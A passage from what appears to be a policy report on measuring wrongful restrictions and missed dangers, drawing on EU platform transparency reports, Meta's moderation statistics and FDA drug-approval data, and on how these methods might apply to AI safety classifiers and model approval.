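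Many of the complaints behind the 63% come from organisations that look for posts they believe break the rules. A group that reported only blatant violations could win every complaint, even against a platform that missed almost nothing. The 63% therefore isn't a false negative rate, and it doesn't show that platforms miss violations more often than they remove innocent posts.

The complaints are still useful for finding weak spots. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for digiQ, a Slovak association whose cases mostly involved hate speech in Slovak. A platform could respond by testing its Slovak classifier on a random sample of posts. But the Centre overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation, so a regulator that counted each of those complaints as a missed violation would be wrong about most of them.

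The Centre's rulings aren't binding. It issued more than 1,000 rulings on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. A count of posts that platforms later removed would therefore leave out most of these missed violations.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Article 15 of the Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, which standardised the reports from July 2025, names three measures:

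- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items, the share of all decisions that were right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removals that were right, or 1 minus the wrongful share.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the platform caught, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

When violations are rare, accuracy is almost useless on its own. The classifier in the million-request example has an accuracy of 99%, a precision of 0.9% and a recall of 95%. A classifier that blocked nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, but a recall of zero.

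A platform can estimate precision by rechecking a random sample of what it removed. It can't estimate recall that way, because the removed posts don't show how many violations stayed up. A platform that correctly removed 9,600 posts has a recall of 96% if it missed 400 violations, but 10% if it missed 86,400.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The first three columns below give the platforms' own figures. The last column is a calculation from them of how common violations must have been among the items tested, assuming that all three figures describe the same items:

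share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
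| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook reported that it missed nearly half of all violations and that its overall accuracy rounded to 100%. Both can be true because violations are so rare that missing half of them barely lowers overall accuracy.

TikTok's recall figure is far higher than Facebook's, but the two probably measure different things. If about 96% of the items in TikTok's test were violations, they can't have been a random sample of everything people posted. They may have been sampled from items that moderators or software had already flagged, in which case the 94% figure leaves out violations that neither had flagged. A regulator who ranked platforms by recall might then penalize the platform that had searched most thoroughly for violations it had missed.

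Snapchat's figures are inconsistent. Its precision and recall imply that at most about 11% of decisions were wrong, but its accuracy implies that 16% were. The company may have averaged results across countries or drawn the figures from different samples. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is also hard to interpret, especially since it reported 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube may be counting only the videos that software removed without human involvement.

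The breakdowns by language were also incomplete. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Without figures by language, outsiders can't see whether moderation is worse in Slovak than in English.

Even the number of removals is uncertain. Platforms must send a record of each restriction to a public database, and the Commission aligned the database's categories with those of the new transparency reports to make the two comparable, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). When Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' reports with the database, they found that YouTube had reported about 30 million removals of user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database had only 170,000. An error rate calculated from one total could be far off for the other.

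Agreement between the two would be only modestly reassuring, since platforms supply both. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers would obtain the original posts from the platform, classify them independently, and compare the results with the database.

### Testing a published target with complaints

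Complaints can sometimes expose a false claim about error rates, even though the people who complain are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) sets out a method for this. All three authors work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical.

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target. Any wrongful removals that users didn't appeal would only raise that share. The same calculation gave the lower end of the worst-case range used earlier for Anthropic's bans, but it is more useful when there is a promise to compare the result with.

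Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or depend on new evidence. Let D be the number of removals, R the number of reversals, and e the share of reversals that didn't correct a real mistake. Then

wrongful share ≥ (1 − e) × R / D.

In the example, the platform has still missed its target unless e is above 36.2%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible. They think platforms would rarely be wrong about so many of their own reversals, but in Medicare Advantage, independent reviewers would have called perhaps half of the successfully appealed refusals correct. If e were that high, the example would no longer show that the platform missed its target.

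The method also requires every reversal in R to belong to a removal in D. If a platform counts all reversals made between January and June, some will concern posts it removed the previous year. Once the records match, a regulator doesn't need to wait for the last appeal to find that a platform has exceeded its limit. The platform in the example exceeds its limit when 30,000 reversals have arrived, which is 64% of the eventual total.

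Reports of missed violations put a similar limit on recall. Let C be the number of posts that the platform first left up and later removed after a report, under the same rules and on the same evidence. If T is the number of correct removals, then

recall ≤ T / (T + C).

If a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them, at most 953,000 were correct. If it also missed 140,000 violations, its recall (the share of all violations that it removed) is at most 87%, and a claim of 95% must be false. However, the removal count has to cover every team and system. If another team had correctly removed 2 million violations that the count left out, recall could be as high as 95.5% and the claim could be true.

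Comparing a platform's reversals with its own audit, instead of with a target, can reveal faulty data but is a poor way to detect worsening moderation. Suppose an audit puts the wrongful share of removals at no more than 2%, with 97.5% confidence, but the platform has already reversed 4.7% of its removals. Either the audit or the records are probably faulty. If moderation had simply worsened, an accurate audit would have counted the extra mistakes, and its upper limit would have been higher.

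A platform may have missed the target even if no breach is found, since the unappealed removals could include many mistakes. It could also avoid being found in breach by granting fewer appeals. Anthropic's overturned bans in early 2026 came to 0.37% of its bans, so they couldn't have disproved a promise to keep the wrongful share below 1%, even if the true share was higher.

The Act currently provides little basis for this method. It requires platforms to publish past results but not to set a target in advance, and it doesn't define accuracy. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. Comparing that figure with the appeals would be pointless, because both come from the same data. A platform could also describe only its procedures, much as OpenAI did in its European report for 2024.

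### Sampling what users see

To find violations that nobody reported, platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Reviewers check the content seen in a random sample of views. Facebook (2021) preferred this to an older measure, the share of removed hate speech that it had found before users reported it. That share had passed 97%, but it didn't account for the hate speech that Facebook had missed.

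Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 7 to 8 of every 10,000 Facebook views were of content that broke the rules on nudity, and 20 to 21 were of violent or graphic content. YouTube's similar measure excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube (2021) put it at 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 when it began publishing the measure.

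Prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, differs from the false negative rate. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos that break the rules, and the platform removes 900 before anyone watches them, so the false negative rate is 10%. If the other 100 get 10 views each, out of 10 million views on the platform, prevalence is 0.01%. If one of them then gets another 9,000 views, prevalence rises about tenfold while the false negative rate stays the same. Prevalence is arguably the better measure for a platform, since a post that nobody sees does little harm.

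When violations are rare, a random sample must be large to include enough of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this. It samples more posts that have many views or high risk scores, then weights the results to correct for the imbalance. This gave it 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. An AI model does most of the labelling, and people check some of its work. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential, but it found that they correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a platform that relied on reports would get different results.

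Labelling mistakes are a bigger problem when violations are rare. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of innocent items, then

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 95% and f is 1%. The measured prevalence will be about 1.09%, nearly all of it false alarms. The formula recovers the 0.1%, but only if the platform knows f very precisely. If the platform believes f is 1.05%, its corrected estimate is about 0.05%, or about half the true prevalence. A larger sample wouldn't fix this error.

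Measured prevalence also changes when the reference standard does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of changes to reviewer training and workflows. The estimate rose by about half, apparently with no change in what people saw. Rule changes have a similar effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter gambling rules slightly raised YouTube's measure in 2025.

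Meta credits AI moderation for a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But it had also said that its next reports would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta could find out by labelling the same sample with both methods.

### Meta's effort to make fewer mistakes

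Meta changed its approach to wrongful removals in January 2025, announcing that it would allow more speech and focus automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations. It was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta had turned off some error-prone systems and begun requiring more confidence before removing a post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

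However, a company can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as much content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals also fell by as much as 50%. If mistakes and removals both fell by half, the same share of removals would still be wrong. Higher thresholds should also improve precision, but the improvement can't be calculated from the number of mistakes alone.

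Later in 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. It estimates this from random samples of removed content. Two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements (Meta's *Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was about 91% and 92%. So about 8% or 9% of removals are now wrongful, below the 10% to 20% that Meta estimated for December 2024. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the older estimate left out spam attacks and the newer figures may include some. Spam is a large part of what Meta removes, and if it is easy to recognise, including it would raise precision.

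Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is roughly a false positive rate, not the share of removals that were wrong.

Meta estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up its mistakes, because an overall average can hide large differences between types (*False Positive Volume*, 2025). Suppose a platform removes 200 million spam posts with 95% precision and 5 million violent threats with 70% precision. Its overall precision is 94.4%. Applying that average to the threats would give an estimate of about 280,000 wrongful removals, when the real number is 1.5 million.

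The Appeals Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, about six times the wrongful share that Meta reports from the random sample. Both figures could be right, because people who pursue a dispute that far aren't typical and the two sets of reviewers may read the rules differently.

It is less clear how much the change increased missed violations. In early 2025 the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in mid-2026. At different points Meta has attributed increases to its own effort to reduce mistakes, to people sharing more of this content, to changes in how reviewers label samples, and to real-world events. Meta could measure how much of the rise came from labeling changes by having each new group of reviewers relabel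 a fixed set of old samples and comparing the results.

### Applying these methods to AI

An AI company could copy Meta's precision estimates almost directly. It would draw a random sample of the requests each safety classifier blocked and publish the share that were wrongly blocked. It could also set a maximum share of wrongful account bans in advance, and successful appeals could then show that it had exceeded that limit. An outside dispute body could review bans too, because a banned user can agree to let it read the conversations. The law would need to set a real penalty for companies that send the body nothing, or it would mostly issue default rulings.

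Prevalence sampling is harder to apply to AI restrictions. In the million-request example, 5 of the 989,906 allowed requests were dangerous, about 150 times rarer than views of forbidden nudity on Facebook. An AI labeller that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests would produce about 990 false alarms alongside those five, and experts could check them all. But the labeller might overlook the same disguised requests that had fooled the classifier. Dangerous requests are also harder for reviewers to recognise than nudity, because they can look just like harmless ones. And counting views makes little sense when one answer, read by one person, could do more damage than a million others.

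AI conversations are private, which is the biggest difference from online platforms. A Slovak association can search Facebook for hate speech and report what the company missed, but it can't search other people's AI chats. The number of confirmed misses would therefore stay close to zero however many violations were actually missed, so the upper limit on recall would stay close to 100%.

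## How drug regulators learn from approvals and refusals

Drug regulators resemble a government ruling on frontier models more closely than content moderators do, because they rule on a few dozen new drugs a year rather than millions of posts. They also have decades of follow-up to learn from. In drug approval, a "false positive" usually means approving a bad drug, whereas in this report it means imposing an unwarranted restriction.

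| What happens | Usual term in drug approval | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves a bad drug | False positive, or Type I error | False negative, or missed danger |
| The regulator refuses a good drug | False negative, or Type II error | False positive, or wrongful restriction |

A drug is bad if its harms outweigh its benefits. Even a pill with no effect can be bad if patients take it instead of a treatment that works.

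### What a trial fixes in advance

In a standard trial, researchers randomly give half the patients the new drug and the other half a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the average results. Chance alone will produce some difference, so they decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a pass. According to *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), trials are usually designed so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing (the significance level) and a drug with the hoped-for effect has an 80% chance (the power).

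Researchers can set the significance level simply by moving the pass mark, but they have to buy power with patients. They calculate

Z = difference between the group averages / (σ × √(2/n)),

where σ is the standard deviation of patients' results and n is the number of patients in each group. For a useless drug, Z varies around zero and exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time. For a drug with a true effect of δ, it varies around (δ/σ) × √(n/2), and the power reaches 80% when that figure is 2.80. If the drug improves the average result by an eighth of a standard deviation, this takes about 1,005 patients per group. Raising the power to 90% takes 1,345.

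In this report's terms, such a trial has a false negative rate of 2.5% and a false positive rate of 20%. Neither is the regulator's error rate across all applications, which also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. About 80 of the working drugs pass, and so do about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so roughly 22% of the drugs that pass are useless. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, about 3% of the drugs that pass would be useless.

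The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted at least two good trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. If the two results are independent, a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. In the first example, fewer than 1% of the drugs that passed both would then be useless, but 36 of the 100 working drugs would fail at least one trial.

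The FDA's decisions also depend on more than whether a trial met its main goal. In November 2026 it refused drugs from Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics, and *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) uses both as examples of companies that had met that goal and were still refused. Companies abandon many drugs that fail without submitting them, so the applications that reach the agency are a selected group. A trial can also measure the wrong outcome, and the 2.5% does not include that error.

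The 2.5% also doesn't cover rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 5,000, there is about an 82% chance that a trial giving the drug to 1,005 people will have no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will be harmed.

### Warnings and withdrawals after approval

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the FDA once a drug is on sale. Many cases go unreported, as with AI incidents, and a report alone can't show that the drug caused the illness. If the evidence builds up, the FDA can issue a safety announcement or require a boxed warning on the label, the most serious kind. In rare cases the drug leaves the market.

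Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) counted the safety events that followed approval for the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one event. There were 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and only 3 withdrawals. The share of approvals judged mistaken would be 32% if any safety event counted as evidence of a mistake, but about 1.4% if only withdrawals did.

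Neither figure is a false negative rate or a good estimate of the share of approvals that were wrong. Suppose a drug gives cancer patients an extra year of life but damages the liver of 1 in 500. Once the FDA learns of the damage, it adds a warning, and doctors start testing patients' livers. The approval was still right, and the warning makes the drug safer to use. A drug that does nothing, good or bad, may never get a warning, even though approving it was a mistake.

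Cancer drugs provide a rough check on whether later safety actions indicate a mistaken approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence. Safety actions affected 26 of the 33 drugs whose first use went on to win full approval, and only 6 of the 11 whose first use was withdrawn. The difference could easily be chance, but if safety actions were a good sign of a mistaken approval, they should have been more common in the withdrawn group. Perhaps more patients used the fully approved drugs, and over a longer period, which gave doctors more opportunity to notice problems.

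A low count of safety events could also mean that monitoring is too weak. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, Brennan (2017) reports Downing's comment that the analysis couldn't show whether the "right number" of events were being found. The median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, so last year's approvals will nearly always look better than those of a decade ago.

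A regulator can learn more from comparing the 222 drugs with each other than from the total. Safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline, and less than half as frequent for drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days. So speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem. A plausible explanation is that reviewers quickly approve drugs with strong evidence, and that a deadline forces them to decide on the doubtful ones.

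### Approvals that come with a test

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. The company needs to show an effect only on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that should predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the benefit doesn't appear, the FDA or the company can withdraw that use of the drug. The FDA therefore gets a planned check on its approvals, which is rare in regulation.

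*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 accelerated approvals for cancer granted from 1992 to 2022. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug can have several. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still pending.

Of all the approvals, 19% failed. The share is 23% among those with a known outcome, and it would reach 39% of all approvals if every pending one failed too. The pending approvals may well fail more often than the rest, because withdrawal took longer than conversion, with a median of 3.8 years against 3.1. When the confirmatory trial hadn't begun by the time of approval, the median time to withdrawal was 7.3 years.

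A drug can also be withdrawn without proof that it is bad. Of the 31 withdrawals, 9 happened because confirmatory evidence was missing. In the other 22 (13% of all the approvals), the drug showed no benefit or raised concerns about safety or effectiveness.

Some of the conversions may be mistakes as well. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that for more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial again relied on surrogate endpoints. Of the cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2017 whose benefit the FDA considered verified, only 20% had been shown to help patients live longer. Slowing tumour growth can be worthwhile even if it doesn't extend life, so the other 80% weren't all errors. But a confirmatory trial is a poor check on the original trial if it has the same weakness.

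Naci and colleagues also estimated how much patients on Medicare gained from the early approvals. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs under accelerated approval, and 17% of those patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain. If the FDA had made everyone wait for the confirmatory trials, most of the loss would have come from delaying those three.

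### Good drugs refused or delayed

The FDA learns much less from its refusals than from its approvals, because hardly anyone takes a refused drug. The best evidence about refusals comes from companies that resubmit their drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on first submission and refused the other 151. Companies resubmitted 87 of the refused drugs, and the FDA approved 71 of these, a median of 435 days after the first refusal.

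The FDA may have been right to refuse these 71 drugs at first, since a company often had to supply better evidence or change the product before it could succeed. A later approval therefore doesn't show that the refusal was a wrongful restriction. In 24 of the 151 refusals, for instance, the right dose was uncertain, and a drug resubmitted at half the dose is not quite the same product. Many of these cases would be coded as "conditions met" in the scheme for reversals. If the drugs were good all along, however, patients lost more than a year of treatment.

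The reasons for refusal help to distinguish the refused drugs that eventually won approval from those that never did. Problems with effectiveness came up for 39% of the first group and 76% of the second. Safety problems were about equally common in both, at 52% and 54%, so companies must have been able to answer many of the safety objections, with a further study or a different dose. But eleven of the refused drugs had more deaths in the treated group than in the comparison group, and none of them won approval during the study period.

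Companies never resubmitted the other 64 drugs, so, as with banned users who don't appeal, we can't tell how many would have succeeded. Some were hopeless, while others may have been good drugs whose makers ran out of money. The share of refused drugs that could eventually have won approval is therefore between 47% and 89%.

#### Refusal letters

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the reasons. The agency kept most of these letters confidential until 2025, and companies described them as they liked. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for refusal listed in the letters.

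If the FDA published all its refusal letters, outsiders could sort refusals by cause and follow what happened next. The first large batch, published in July 2025, covered only drugs that the FDA had since approved, so using it to estimate how often refused drugs later succeed would give 100%. The FDA also paused publication in April 2026, after a legal petition on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, and resumed in July. By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

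#### Drugs approved elsewhere first

Regulators can learn what would have happened without a restriction by looking at countries that did not impose it. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, because she wanted better evidence of its safety. Thousands of children abroad were born with severe birth defects after their mothers took the drug. Those births showed that she had been right, which regulators could not have learned from American records alone.

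The comparison can also show that the stricter country did worse. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that several useful drugs had reached British patients years before they reached American patients, a delay he called the drug lag.

Suppose two countries rule on the same 100 drugs. Both approve 70 and both refuse 15. The stricter country also refuses 10 that the other approves, and approves 5 that the other refuses. If 6 of those 10 prove to be good drugs, at least 6 of the stricter country's 25 refusals were wrongful, or 24%. Nobody learns whether the 15 that both refused were good, so the share of wrongful refusals could be as high as 84%. Their agreement on those 15 is weak evidence that the refusals were right, since both countries probably read the same trials.

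Two regulators can disagree about a drug without either being wrong. China approved Summit's lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, in 2024, two years before the FDA refused it. One regulator may have made a mistake, or both may have decided sensibly for patients who differ in their other treatments or under laws that require different evidence.

### Which error regulators fear

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that the FDA protects its reputation, and that approving a harmful drug and delaying a beneficial one affect that reputation very differently. If the agency approves a drug that disables people, newspapers print the victims' names and Congress holds hearings. When patients die because a drug that would have saved them was delayed, their families may never learn that it existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial before approving a drug.

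The FDA's history gives this some support, because Congress twice tightened the rules for approving drugs after a harm that everybody could see. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in a similar way, recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Congress responded a year later by requiring companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide, it required evidence of effectiveness too.

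But patients and the press can make delay visible too. Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster on diseases with well-organised patients and plenty of press coverage. AIDS activists protested outside the agency in 1988, and it introduced accelerated approval in 1992. In Sacks and colleagues' sample, the FDA approved 72% of cancer drugs at the first attempt but only 31% of drugs for lung disease and allergies. That fits Carpenter's finding, although the cancer drugs may have been better or the need for them greater. Deadlines also push the FDA towards approval. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety events, which suggests that the pressure sometimes makes the agency approve drugs too readily.

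Even a careful regulator with no reputation to protect might delay approving a drug when better evidence is on its way, because withdrawing a drug takes years. Carpenter's argument gives a reason to suspect that the FDA is too strict, but finding out whether it is requires comparing the harm from approving bad drugs with the harm from delaying or refusing good ones.

### Working out the best error rates

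Montazerhodjat and Lo attempted that comparison for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Their model is a version of the cost rule. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by c₁, through its side effects, and refusing a working drug harms each patient by c₂, through the untreated disease. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays a working drug for everyone else. They use the model to find the trial size and pass mark that together minimize the expected harm.

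They measured c₂ from national health statistics:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

Years lived with disability is a measure that weights each year of illness by its severity. The value of c₂ is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Similar statistics on the side effects of medical treatment gave a c₁ of 0.07 for every disease.

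If useless and working drugs are equally common, the best pass mark for a given trial size is

m/2 + ln(c₁/c₂) / m,

where m is the average Z for a working drug. In the pancreatic cancer trial m is 2.83, so the pass mark is 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96. A useless drug would clear it about 28% of the time.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs refused |
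|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The best significance level was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, which included diabetes, breast cancer and prostate cancer. A later version of the paper, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

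For pancreatic cancer, the looser pass mark does less total harm than a conventional one, even though it approves more useless drugs. A conventional trial of about the same size would approve 2.5% of useless drugs and refuse about 20% of working ones, while the looser pass mark approves 27.9% and refuses 1.2%. Each useless drug approved counts as a harm of 0.07 per patient, and each working drug refused counts as 0.71. For 100 drugs of each kind, the harm per patient is 2.5 × 0.07 + 20 × 0.71, or about 14.4, with the conventional trial and 27.9 × 0.07 + 1.2 × 0.71, or about 2.8, with the looser pass mark.

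These answers depend heavily on the inputs, some of which are doubtful. The model assumes that half of the drugs entering the trial work. If only one in ten did, the best significance level for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8.5%, which is still looser than 2.5% but much closer to it. Using the same c₁ for every disease is also hard to defend, because many cancer drugs are highly toxic. If their side effects were five times as bad as the model assumes, the best level would be about 12%, even if half of the drugs worked.

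A looser standard could also lead companies to test drugs they would otherwise have dropped, because each would have a 28% chance of passing. If one drug in ten worked, about 72% of the drugs that passed would be useless, and doctors would have no easy way to tell which. The model also leaves out financial costs. Naci and colleagues estimate that Medicare's extra spending on early access to breast cancer drugs came to about $4.5 million for each year of life gained, money that could have gone to other patients.

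The method's best defence is that critics can change any of these inputs and see how the answer changes. The conventional 2.5% false positive rate also relies on assumptions, but they are hidden. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from it and found that a trial with that rate and 90% power would be ideal for a mild disease (c₂ of 0.02) affecting about 17,500 people, and few of the diseases that kill Americans are as mild and rare as this.

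### What AI approval would need

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, then director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. The White House later appeared to soften that position, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval in October.

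*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them, and that a computing threshold may cover safe models.

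The lack of randomized experiments is the biggest obstacle to AI regulators learning as the FDA does. Random assignment lets a drug regulator calculate how often a useless drug will pass a trial, for example 2.5% of the time. Testers who spend thousands of hours trying to break a model's safeguards and fail have learned something, but they can't calculate a similar error rate. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that people also knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. The lack of good tests today is therefore a weak reason not to require them, but a stronger reason not to trust the regulator's first few years of decisions.

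Even good tests would mostly measure surrogate endpoints. A regulator can test whether a model explains how to make a pathogen, but not whether an attack will follow. Cancer researchers know that tumour shrinkage is an unreliable guide to survival because they have also measured survival. An AI regulator could similarly check its tests against common harms such as fraud by requiring developers to track those harms after release, but it could not run a confirmatory trial for a catastrophe that may never happen.

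A regulator that approved AI models would also learn slowly from its decisions. If it reviewed five frontier models a year, it would need about 60 years to review as many models as there were drug applications (302) in the study by Sacks and colleagues. And a drug's first safety event took a median of 4.2 years to appear, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. By the time the regulator learned whether approving a model was a mistake, hardly anyone would still be using it.

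*Certified Safe* bases most of its design on the US system for certifying aircraft, and noted in 2024 that American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. A mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Even so, the record is good evidence that regulators miss few dangerous aircraft. It doesn't show how many safe designs they delayed or discouraged, and an AI regulator that reported only accidents would leave the same kind of error unmeasured.

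To learn from refusals, the regulator would have to publish them with reasons and record what changed before each later approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the current informal process may be worse, because it has no public standard for what makes a model safe enough, no published reasoning and no proper appeal. Without a public standard, a developer can't know what to fix before resubmitting.

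Accelerated approval may be the easiest part of drug regulation to copy. An AI regulator could allow a limited release on condition that the developer measures specified harms by a fixed date, and end the permission if the results are bad or don't arrive. Tibau and colleagues' figures are a reason to require that the measurement begin before the release. This approach would work only for models that run on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

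## Incidents and near-misses as evidence of missed dangers

To learn about the dangers it let through, a regulator has to start with harm that happened, or nearly happened, and ask whether a restriction should have prevented it. Appeals and resubmitted applications reveal little about these dangers.

### When an incident counts as a miss

An incident is a false negative when a restriction applied and could have stopped the harm but did not. If no restriction applied, or the one in place could never have stopped that kind of harm, the incident shows a gap in coverage. The two need different remedies, because retraining a classifier has no effect on requests that never pass through it. They also need separate counts. If 9 of a company's 12 incidents involved models running without the classifier, only the other 3 belong in an estimate of the classifier's false negative rate.

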